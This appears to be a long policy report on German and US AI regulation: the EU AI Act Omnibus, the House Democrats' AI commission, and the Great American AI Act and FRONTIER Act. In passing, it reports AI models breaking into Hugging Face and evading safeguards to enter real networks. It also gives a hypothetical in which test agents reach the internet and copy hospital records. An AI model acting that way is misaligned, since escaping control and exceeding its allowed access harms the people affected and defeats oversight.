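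The final agreement, *Verantwortung für Deutschland* (CDU, CSU und SPD, 2025), kept that emphasis. The partners promised a programme to provide 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train large models. They also adopted much of the CDU/CSU's data policy, including a plan to replace burdensome consent rules with a right to opt out, as far as EU law allows. But they committed to supporting the EU's laws on online platforms, according to Mondaq's *Digital Policy Highlights of the German Coalition Agreement 2025*. The SPD also accepted the digital ministry, which Basic Thinking (2025) reported the CDU would lead.

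Merz gave the ministry to Karsten Wildberger, who had run Ceconomy, the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. Wildberger had never sat in parliament but had belonged to the leadership of the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU. The association had asked the next government for a digital ministry with real power over budgets, and its *Empfehlungen für die neue Bundesregierung* also called for the minister to have a veto on digital matters. Wildberger's ministry received the right to approve major federal spending on computer systems, a much weaker power than a veto over other ministers' laws.

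Wildberger's appointment gave business a more direct route into government than Labour's secondees had, since he would decide policy rather than advise on it. He came from a retailer that used AI but did not train frontier models. That background suggests he would sympathize with companies that find the AI Act's paperwork expensive, but it is little guide to how he would deal with OpenAI.

### Changing the AI Act from office

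The Act had become law in August 2024, so Merz's government had to persuade the Commission, the other member states and the European Parliament to amend it. Its opportunity came with the Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Germany sent in a position paper on AI in October 2025, before the Commission had published its proposal.

On 21 April 2026 the digital ministry sent the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, a letter listing the federal government's demands in the negotiations, which were then still under way (Bundesregierung, 2026). The letter is the best official evidence of what Germany wanted. Many of the demands had appeared in the opposition's papers.

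| Subject | What the CDU/CSU wanted in opposition | What the government asked for in office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of AI | Leave out conventional software | Confirm that simple statistical models, such as linear regression, are outside the Act |
| High-risk uses | Count a use as high-risk only if the particular application is risky, and shorten the list | Clarify the category and remove some uses from the list |
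| Overlap with other laws | Rely on existing rules for each industry wherever possible | Let companies prove compliance through the procedures their industry already uses |
| Fundamental-rights assessment | Delete it | Delete it |
| Security agencies | Let them use AI where necessary | Keep them under national supervision, outside the EU AI Office's control |

The fundamental-rights assessment is the clearest example of continuity. Merz asked Scholz's government to have it removed in July 2023, and his own government asked for the same thing in October 2025, for a slightly different reason. In opposition, the group said that other parts of the AI Act already covered the matter, whereas the government argued that the assessment required by data-protection law was enough. The data-protection assessment also considers people's rights, but a company has to make one only when a system processes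 personal data. The government noted in April that the European Parliament's position was largely the same as its own.

In the letter, the government insisted that it did not want to reduce the level of protection. But a few days earlier, at the Hannover trade fair, Merz had promised to take industrial AI out of the EU rules altogether, according to Edinger (2026), *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*, in the left-wing daily Junge Welt.

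Some other German politicians were not persuaded that the Act was the problem. In late 2025 Bavaria, which the CSU governs, asked the Bundesrat to declare that the Act was increasingly acting as an "AI brake". Critics in the chamber replied in the committee recommendations that Bavaria had not shown this, and that the states had called the Act a milestone for trust in AI only that July (Bundesrat, 2025). In December the Bundesrat adopted a milder resolution, welcoming the EU's effort to regulate AI uniformly and warning that the rules should not become a brake (Bundesrat, 2025).

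The Omnibus took effect in July 2026. Its best-known change delays the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

It is harder to establish how much of this was Germany's doing. The government did not mention the deadlines in its April letter, though it had reason to claim credit for them. On 18 November 2025, at a summit in Berlin, Germany and France publicly called for the high-risk rules to start 12 months late. The Commission published its proposal the next day with the two dates that later became law, so it had clearly decided before the summit. The October paper and private conversations may have helped, but the Commission had its own reason to act, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. Germany was probably an influential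 supporter of a delay that would have happened anyway. Its influence is easier to see in the demands on industrial rules and the rights assessment, which it pursued for years.

Merz got only part of what he promised in Hannover. The Omnibus did not remove industry from the Act altogether, since it sets a date for AI in regulated products. Manufacturers gained a year to prepare, and the government will have to negotiate again if it wants more.

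### After the summer of 2026

The Omnibus was finished before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the incidents did change what the German government said about frontier AI. In September Merz signed the Norwegian and Finnish call for binding safety rules for the most powerful models, which Britain did not sign. He was one of 22 signatories, according to taz's *Staatschefs fordern Regeln für menschliche Kontrolle*. Another was Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president and also a CDU member.

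The signatories justified the call by pointing to recent cases in which AI systems had evaded safeguards and entered real computer networks. They wanted companies to let independent experts test new models thoroughly before release, and governments to tell each other about serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to consider an international body that would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI passed certain levels of capability. On 26 September the foreign minister, Johann Wadephul of the CDU, told the UN General Assembly that voluntary commitments by AI companies were not good enough. He wanted the companies to test models before release and report security flaws, as n-tv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reported.

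This is a real change from the election programme, in which the CDU/CSU had warned much more about over-regulation than about any danger from AI. But it does not contradict the government's work on the Omnibus, because the high-risk duties that Germany wanted to loosen apply to companies such as machine builders, while the September call is about a few frontier developers, nearly all American or Chinese. In July 2023 the Christian Democrats had already wanted the strictest model rules to apply only to the largest developers. Strict rules for those companies would put little burden on German industry, so Merz could support them without disappointing the businesses that had backed his campaign against the AI Act.

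The call also asked for little that the AI Act does not already require of frontier developers that sell in Europe, as Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected. In dpa-AFX's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the EU could act at once by enforcing its existing laws. He wanted prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Spielkamp may underrate the value of common rules, since European law gives Germany no say over a test inside a Californian laboratory unless the company also sells the model in Europe. But he identified a way to judge Merz's new position that does not depend on Trump or the UN. Germany can press the Commission to enforce the existing duties on frontier developers as persistently as it pressed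 for changes to the rules on its own industry.

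## The House Democrats' AI commission and the dispute over who leads

While in opposition, Germany's Christian Democrats could argue about an AI law that the EU was already writing. Democrats in the US House of Representatives had no general federal AI law to react to, so in December 2025 their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a commission on AI. The party has since won both chambers of Congress, and Jeffries is almost certain to become speaker, who largely controls which bills the House votes on. But the commission does not appear to have published a plan, and some of the Democrats who expect to chair committees in January have been lobbying against creating a new AI committee.

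### The bipartisan task force, 2024

House Democrats had first worked on AI with Republicans. In February 2024 Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, created the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. Its members consulted companies, officials, academics and lawyers for almost a year, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), and delivered their report to Jeffries and Johnson on 17 December.

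The report had 253 pages and 66 findings. A summary on Mondaq gives the number of recommendations as 85, while CRA and GovTech give it as 89. The members wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors and Congress to proceed in small steps. Many of their recommendations asked Congress to study, support or monitor something. For example, their recommendation on whether federal law should preempt state AI laws was to study the rules that already applied in each sector. They also suggested that Congress keep monitoring the risks of open models, which anyone can download and change.

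It is hard to tell when Congress has followed advice like this, because monitoring a risk doesn't require passing a law. The members called it "unreasonable" to expect immediate action, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*, and Lieu described the report as "only the first step".

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the report's recommendations Congress has followed. Donald Trump returned to office five weeks after the report came out, and in 2025 Republican leaders twice tried to preempt state AI laws instead of studying whether to do so. Congress made it a crime that year to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. This fits the task force's advice to counter harm from deepfakes, but senators had introduced the bill before the report came out. By September 2026, House committees had approved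 dozens of bipartisan AI bills that the full House had not yet taken up. The task force may have influenced some of them, but Congress has not passed the general framework that the report was supposed to prepare.

### A commission of Democrats only

Jeffries announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on 9 December 2025. "Unfortunately, Republicans abandoned the Bipartisan Task Force on AI," he said (Office of Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). Zoe Lofgren, one of the commission's leaders, added that Republicans had been "largely MIA" on AI in that Congress.

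That was a partisan account, but Democrats had reason to complain. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and most of the talks on AI had included little Democratic input (Fox, *Gottheimer will co-chair new House Dem commission on AI*, 2025). The break may have been less formal than "abandoned" suggests. A month later, an article on Lieu's website still described him and Obernolte as the task force's co-chairs (Office of Ted Lieu, *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission*, 2026).

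Five members lead the commission.

| Member | Role | Other position in 2026 | What they stressed at the launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ted Lieu, California | Co-chair | Vice chair of the House Democrats | Competitiveness, with guardrails against serious harm |
| Josh Gottheimer, New Jersey | Co-chair | Senior Democrat on the intelligence subcommittee for cyber issues | Staying ahead of other countries and educating Congress |
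| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | Co-chair | Member of the House Science Committee | Enforceable rules, civil rights and jobs |
| Zoe Lofgren, California | Ex officio co-chair | Ranking member, Science, Space and Technology | Keeping members in touch with researchers and industry |
| Frank Pallone, New Jersey | Ex officio co-chair | Ranking member, Energy and Commerce | Learning from state laws instead of blocking them |

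Lofgren and Pallone joined because of their committee posts, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). Including them was sensible because their committees would handle much of any AI law, and a commission without them could easily have produced a plan that they, as the likely chairs, ignored.

Jeffries asked the commission to meet throughout 2026 and "develop policy expertise" with the industry, other interested groups and the permanent committees. He did not set a date for a report or require the commission to write a bill. All House Democrats could take part, and those who had served on the bipartisan task force would have "key roles".

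Advocacy groups objected to the choice of co-chairs before the commission had met with Jeffries. The Revolving Door Project (2026), which campaigns against corporate influence in government, and ten other groups pointed to the co-chairs' ties to the technology industry in a letter of 8 January. Gottheimer, for instance, once worked for Microsoft and owns shares in large technology companies. The groups also complained that Lieu had warned against regulating AI quickly.

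Lieu and Foushee described the commission's task differently. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), Lieu said the commission was focused on getting a federal standard through Congress, and asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from Congress or from 17 states. Foushee wanted the whole country to gain from AI, and cited her record on antitrust and civil rights. The two aims are compatible, but Lieu's is easier to judge because Congress either passes a standard or does not.

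### Whom the commission heard and what it published

The commission spent the first half of 2026 listening to outside groups and other members. In March the four co-chairs of the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of pro-union members, asked it to include union representatives on every panel and to oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. They wanted Democrats to offer a "unified and coherent vision" instead of giving in to the industry's wish for light regulation. They also argued that workers could influence how employers used AI only if they were free to unionize.

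In May, Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee spent two days around San Francisco. They visited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the College of San Mateo and met the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford, according to *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. They also met students, labour experts, state officials, start-up founders and companies. The office did not name the companies, so its account does not show whether the co-chairs met a frontier developer. It is less informative than the British register that listed who paid for Peter Kyle's visit to the same area. Gottheimer said they had returned with "a clearer picture" of a strong federal framework but did not describe the framework.

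The commission's clearest collective statement was its rejection of a discussion draft of a federal AI law, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June. Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer said the same day that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that they could not support it as it stood (Office of Ted Lieu, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). They added that many of the groups they had consulted did not think it could even serve as a basis for talks. According to Legis1, Lieu later told reporters that the draft left out too many issues and criticised its authors for releasing it before building a consensus.

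The co-chairs' opposition to the draft counts against the prediction that they would simply follow the industry. They sided with unions and civil rights groups against a draft co-written by Obernolte, the Republican who had led the bipartisan task force with Lieu. Eighteen months earlier, Lieu and Obernolte had recommended small steps.

Voters learned much less from the rejection about what the commission wanted than about what it opposed. Some Democrats might dislike a draft because its safety rules are weak, and others because it displaces state laws, so they can oppose it together without agreeing on a replacement. Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer said they looked forward to "developing thoughtful AI policies" but did not name any.

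On 16 July the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, sent the co-chairs a letter signed by about 30 groups, including the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The groups asked for independent audits for bias, privacy protections, money for retraining and no preemption of state laws. Above all, they wanted Congress to write "disparate impact" liability into law for AI. This would let a Black tenant sue over screening software that rejected Black applicants unfairly often, without having to prove intent to discriminate. The Trump administration has been trying to get rid of this kind of liability, and the groups argued that intent is nearly impossible to prove when software makes the decision.

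These demands would matter to people whom an algorithm had rejected for a flat or a job, but they do little about frontier AI. An auditor checking tenant screening for bias would not test whether a model could escape from a laboratory, so a commission could support "independent audits" without specifying which dangers the auditors should look for.

### The promised framework and the September letters

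Warnings from Anthropic's Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei in September 2026 put pressure on Jeffries to say more. On 13 September he told ABC that Congress should "act urgently" to slow the pace of AI development. ABC Color's *Demócratas en el Congreso urgen ralentizar la IA tras las alarmas* (2026) noted that he did not say which measures he would support. He said House Democrats would meet on 15 September and that AI would be a "high priority".

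Jeffries also promised an aggressive framework for AI that month, but he does not appear to have published one by 4 December. In November, after the election, Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* described the rules he would push for as "yet to be determined". The 15 September meeting does not seem to have produced an agreed bill either.

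The day after the meeting, 107 House Democrats, about half the party's members in the House, wrote to Johnson. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lieu, Trahan, Sam Liccardo and George Whitesides led the letter, which asked him to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. The signatories accepted that "reasonable minds" might disagree about how to regulate AI, but said nobody could dispute that Congress had to act. That wording made it easy for Democrats with very different plans to sign.

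Johnson refused. He had told CNN that a rushed emergency session would lose the race with China, and that AI companies bore responsibility too, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. His concern about haste has some merit, since a rule written in a week can be a bad one. But Democrats and some Republicans were asking for votes on existing bills as well as new ones. On 16 September, ten members from both parties, including Obernolte, Lieu and Foushee, urged Johnson and Jeffries to bring up the bipartisan bills that committees had already approved (Office of Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The House still left the next day.

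Around the same time, an AI program that one of Jeffries's staff had built to track other Democrats' posts generated a memo recommending "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", according to a Washington Sun story relayed in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026). Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and had never used its material. The memo is therefore poor evidence of his plans, even though his party did spend the autumn mostly on letters and promises of investigations, in line with its advice.

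### What a letter can compel

In October, ranking members of House committees wrote to the five frontier AI companies, asking them to report safety incidents within 48 hours. The companies could legally decline, because a ranking member cannot issue a subpoena. The request still had some force, because a company that doesn't report an incident that later appears in the press will have to explain its silence to the people who asked, and most of them will probably be committee chairs from 3 January.

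A committee chair has much stronger powers. The chair of the House Oversight Committee can follow a voluntary letter with a subpoena after consulting the senior member of the minority, a requirement that lawyers at K&L Gates consider no real obstacle (National Law Review, *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, 2026). The new House still has to adopt its rules, but the lawyers doubt that the committee would limit itself.

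A committee can subpoena the records a company already has, and can do so again whenever it hears of a new incident. But a subpoena cannot create a 48-hour rule. Congress would need a law to make companies report incidents it has not yet heard of, and Trump could veto that law.

If a company refused a subpoena, the House could vote to hold its executives in contempt and refer them to the Justice Department for prosecution. But Trump's appointees run that department and might decline the case. The House could also go to court itself, but that is slow. AI companies are still easier targets than the administration, because they cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications secret. They also want things from Congress, above all a single national rule.

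Democrats have continued to write letters since the election. On 24 November the ranking members of four House committees asked Trump what he had known about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, and requested answers by 8 December. Until January, Trump can ignore that letter, just as the AI companies can ignore the one from October. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many other letters and promises, on subjects from school software to government surveillance. The list is a useful guide to the hearings Democrats want, but it contains far more investigations than a few committees could do well at once.

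### Who will hold the gavels

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Jeffries can lose dozens of Democratic votes on a bill and still pass it in the House. With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to pass a bill that requires 60 votes.

The House Democrats' Steering and Policy Committee recommends a chair for each committee, considering merit, length of service on that committee and commitment to the party's agenda. All House Democrats then vote, and the full House approves the list when the new Congress opens, according to the Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), which the newspaper's AI newsroom compiled from named sources. The ranking member usually becomes chair, but not always. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the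 Financial Services Committee, faces challenges from her colleagues Sean Casten and Bill Foster.

For AI, the usual practice would favour the commission's two ex officio leaders, Lofgren and Pallone. Lofgren is poised to chair the Science Committee, which oversees federal research agencies. She listed AI among her priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, but thought political quarrels might make AI laws "tricker" than laws on quantum computing or fusion power. Pallone is the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, which handles much of technology and consumer law. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell is likely to concentrate on AI as chair of the Commerce Committee, according to The Rio Times.

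Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, not to let allies of the big technology companies chair the committees that handle AI. Bolden reported in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the groups said a chair should support binding safeguards, oppose preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's super PACs. The groups have good reason to focus on chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. But the Steering Committee gives weight to seniority, so it will find it difficult to pass over a long-serving ranking member because of one issue.

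### A select committee or the permanent ones

Some Democrats want a new body to lead on AI. It could be a select committee, which handles one subject across the areas covered by permanent committees, or a joint committee, which has members from both the House and the Senate. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

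In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee on AI. On 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Schumer by 38 votes to 12. The leadership vote does not show what senators think of a joint committee. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

The proposals are easy to confuse with the task force, the commission and a caucus that members launched in November, so it helps to compare their powers.

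| Body | Who sits on it | Can it issue subpoenas? | Can it send a bill to the full House or Senate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bipartisan task force, 2024 | House members from both parties | No | No |
| Democratic commission, 2026 | House Democrats | No | No |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, November 2026 | House members from both parties who choose to join | No | No |
| Select or joint committee, proposed | Members from both parties | Only if Congress gives it the power | Usually not |
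| Permanent committee | Members from both parties, roughly in proportion to seats | Yes | Yes |

The best argument for a select committee is that no permanent committee covers all of AI. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, the Science Committee might handle testing standards, Energy and Commerce consumer protection, Judiciary liability, and Homeland Security the damage to computer networks. A bill covering all of these could wait for months while the chairs negotiated over jurisdiction. A select committee could call the developer's executives once, examine the whole incident and hire staff who understand frontier models. Those staff are scarce, and one committee could use them better than four.

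The questioning of Nvidia gives this argument some support. The letter to Trump needed four ranking members' signatures because its subject fell under four committees. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that on 30 November Republicans angered Democrats by excluding the House Intelligence Committee from that week's questioning of Huang. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said its regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how advanced chips had reached China. A single committee with the right members and security clearances would have made that knowledge harder to exclude. But the majority can decide who asks the questions, as it did here, and it would still have that power over a select committee.

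A joint committee could go further, since the House and the Senate might agree on one text from the start instead of reconciling two. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The think tank is particularly worried about automated AI research and believes the threat is urgent enough that Congress must act decisively. Britain's AISI gave Andy Burnham a similar warning in November. If the danger could grow within a year or two, several committees in each chamber working at their usual pace might be too slow.

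The permanent committees also have a strong case. They can send a bill to the full House, which a select committee usually cannot, so a select committee's proposal would still go to Pallone, Lofgren and the other chairs. The permanent committees' staff already know the agencies that would enforce a law, and the Science Committee has a record of passing technology laws with votes from both parties. A new committee would spend its first months finding members, staff and offices, while the permanent ones can start in January.

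The unfinished bills from 2026 are the best evidence on their side. In September, members of both parties wrote to Johnson and Jeffries that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Those bills had stalled after committee approval, and the speaker largely decides when the House votes. Jeffries will be able to schedule those votes himself, whether or not he creates a select committee. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, because Democrats have not settled the hardest questions, such as who may stop a dangerous training run.

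The chairs who object to a new committee would have to share hearings, publicity and influence with it, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but does not make them wrong. House Democrats had a similar dispute after they won the House in 2018. Pallone questioned the need for a select committee on climate change, and Nancy Pelosi, then about to become speaker, created one that could investigate but not write laws or issue its own subpoenas. It published a long plan in 2020, and the permanent committees kept control of the bills.

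Giving a joint committee more power does not guarantee agreement. In 2011 Congress created one to cut the federal deficit and promised its proposal a quick vote that senators could not filibuster. The committee's six Democrats and six Republicans never agreed on a proposal. A joint committee on AI would face the same difficulty if its Democrats wanted licensing and its Republicans wanted to preempt state laws.

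The most practical arrangement therefore seems to be a House select committee that investigates while the permanent committees write the law. One group of members would get a full picture of what frontier developers are doing, and no chair would lose a bill. The select committee should have subpoena power from the start, because without it the committee would differ from the commission mainly in having Republican members and better staff.

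The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus might do part of this work in the meantime. Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, lead it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It launched with more than two dozen members. The leaders want to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when a system malfunctions. They would ask their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what went wrong, then inform Congress. The caucus cannot force anyone to answer. Its advantage is that it includes Republicans, and any AI law in the next Congress will need Republican votes in the Senate.

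Jeffries could create a select committee without Schumer's help, because the House can establish one by simple majority in the rules it adopts in January. House leaders normally settle such questions privately in the weeks after an election. A joint committee would also need the Senate's agreement. The commission's planned year of meetings ends just before the new Congress begins, and Jeffries does not seem to have said whether it will continue. If he creates no new body in January, responsibility for AI in the House will pass mainly to Pallone and Lofgren, who have helped lead the commission for a year without publishing a plan.

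## Writing a bill with the majority: the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In the spring of 2026, without waiting for the commission or for her party to win the House, Lori Trahan negotiated a federal AI bill with Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the bipartisan task force with Ted Lieu. Obernolte accepted binding rules for frontier developers. In return, Trahan accepted that federal law would preempt state laws on how companies build AI models, though many Democrats wanted to protect those laws. By 4 December the House had apparently not voted on the rules, and Trahan was rewriting the deal to leave states more power.

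### Why each of them needed the other

Republicans had already failed twice to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on such laws from Trump's main budget bill, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte had supported the ten-year ban. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), by the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, he then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a new bill. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her.

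A preemption law needs Democratic votes in the Senate, so Obernolte benefited greatly from having a Democratic co-author. Trahan needed a partner even more, because a minority member can write a bill but cannot get it a hearing. However, neither could promise their party's support. Both sat on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that handles consumer protection, but neither held a leadership post on the full committee, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out. In a joint article, they argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

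They published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June with two more Democrats and two more Republicans. Its four parts covered rules for frontier developers, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research. The workforce part would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

A bill that broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, and any of them could have held it up. The sponsors therefore put most of the draft into 11 smaller bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Dividing the draft helped its easier parts advance, but it also meant Congress could pass the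 research grants without the safety rules.

### What the June draft required of developers

The strictest rules would have applied to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. That would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Most companies that only use AI in their daily work would have had no new safety duties, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

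The duties were meant to prevent catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) summarised the definition in the draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the full wording of the later version, which is very similar. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

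- It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition requires a single incident, thousands of small AI frauds would not count, even if they cost more than $1 billion in total.

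Under the draft, a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion, for example, would have to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan would state which capabilities the company regarded as dangerous, how it protected its model from theft, and how it decided whether to release a model or let its own staff use it. The company would also have to publish the results of its risk assessments when it released a model. Every six months a licensed auditor, with access to the company's staff, records and systems, would check whether the company had followed the plan and whether the plan was good enough.

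Suppose the developer's engineers find that agents in an internal test have reached the internet and copied patient records from a hospital. This would probably count as a "critical safety incident", because the company had lost control of its model. The company would have 15 days to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models with companies' voluntary cooperation. If the agents had also switched off equipment in intensive care, it would have only 24 hours.

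The draft set fines of up to $1 million a day. If the company reported the theft on 30 March, 14 days late, it could owe $14 million, or 0.7% of its annual revenue. A company about to sell shares might prefer the fine to the publicity. But federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction, and an auditor with full access to the records might find the incident anyway.

### What the states would give up

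The draft would have displaced every state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people and companies used AI, and victims could still sue a developer under ordinary state law, which Trahan's separate CLAIM Act addresses. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists the laws affected and describes the first three on its list as "federalized", because the federal law would adopt their main requirements.

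| State law | What it requires | What would replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Similar federal duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Similar federal duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus independent audits | Similar federal duties, with licensed auditors |
| California, AB 2013 | Developers of any size publish summaries of their training data | Federal disclosure for frontier models only |
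| California, SB 942 (part) | AI companies with over a million monthly users mark the images, audio and video their systems generate | Voluntary federal standards |

The exchange was roughly fair for the first three laws, and Trahan's office could say that it extended their protections to the whole country. State attorneys general would still be able to enforce the rules, so the public would not depend entirely on the Justice Department. But California would have lost a binding rule on marking AI-generated content and gotten voluntary standards instead. Trahan's office defended giving up the training-data law by saying that it also burdened start-ups and open-source developers.

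The preemption would have ended three years after the law passed. Broadband Breakfast reported that the audit and transparency duties would expire at the same time, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives an expiry date only for the preemption. If only the preemption expired, those duties would continue, and companies that wanted to keep one national rule would have to return to Congress and offer something for it.

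### The arguments over the draft

Sponsors said a clear national standard would make it easier for American companies to compete, and states and parents could still protect children (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

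Bullock made a better case for the federal rules, although he opposed passing the draft as it stood. He thinks AI may soon need serious regulation, that only the federal government has the staff and legal authority to carry it out, and that building the necessary expertise will take years. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from its current $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows.

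He also showed where state laws are weak. California can require xAI to publish a safety plan but cannot easily ensure that the plan is good, and xAI has complied with a brief, general document. Under the Illinois law, the developer pays its auditor and state officials have no explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors would compete to be lenient. CAISI could license auditors, set minimum standards for their work and revoke the licences of those that did it poorly.

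Bullock objected to the breadth of the preemption. No earlier preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no direct precedent for interpreting it. He thought most AI safety groups would support the draft or stay neutral if it displaced only state laws on catastrophic risk, but he judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

The draft also relied on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock replied that Congress should still create the legal powers, so that officials could use them once they became more worried. That argument would be convincing if the states kept their own laws in the meantime, but under the draft they would have lost those laws, and a reluctant federal agency would have written the replacements.

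The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge objected to the preemption, as did the AFL-CIO union federation. Critics quoted by Tech Times saw little difference between "federalizing" a state law and abolishing it. Trahan had already faced considerable criticism over preemption before the draft came out, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The leaders of her party's AI commission rejected the draft the day it came out.

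Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers did not expect the draft to get through committee or the House, partly because some companies also disliked it.

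### How the FRONTIER Act changed the deal

Obernolte and Trahan used the comments to revise the frontier rules before introducing them as H.R. 9925.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who faces the strictest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | Licensed assessors at least every six months for that top group. An annual audit for developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
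| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | The commerce secretary can suspend it for up to 45 days, then for 90 days at a time |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating how developers build models | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
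| When the preemption ends | After three years | Never |

The same developer, with annual revenue of $2 billion, would have to report the stolen hospital records by Thursday 4 March. If it still waited until 30 March, it would be 26 days late and could owe $26 million. The FRONTIER Act is much stricter than the draft in this respect.

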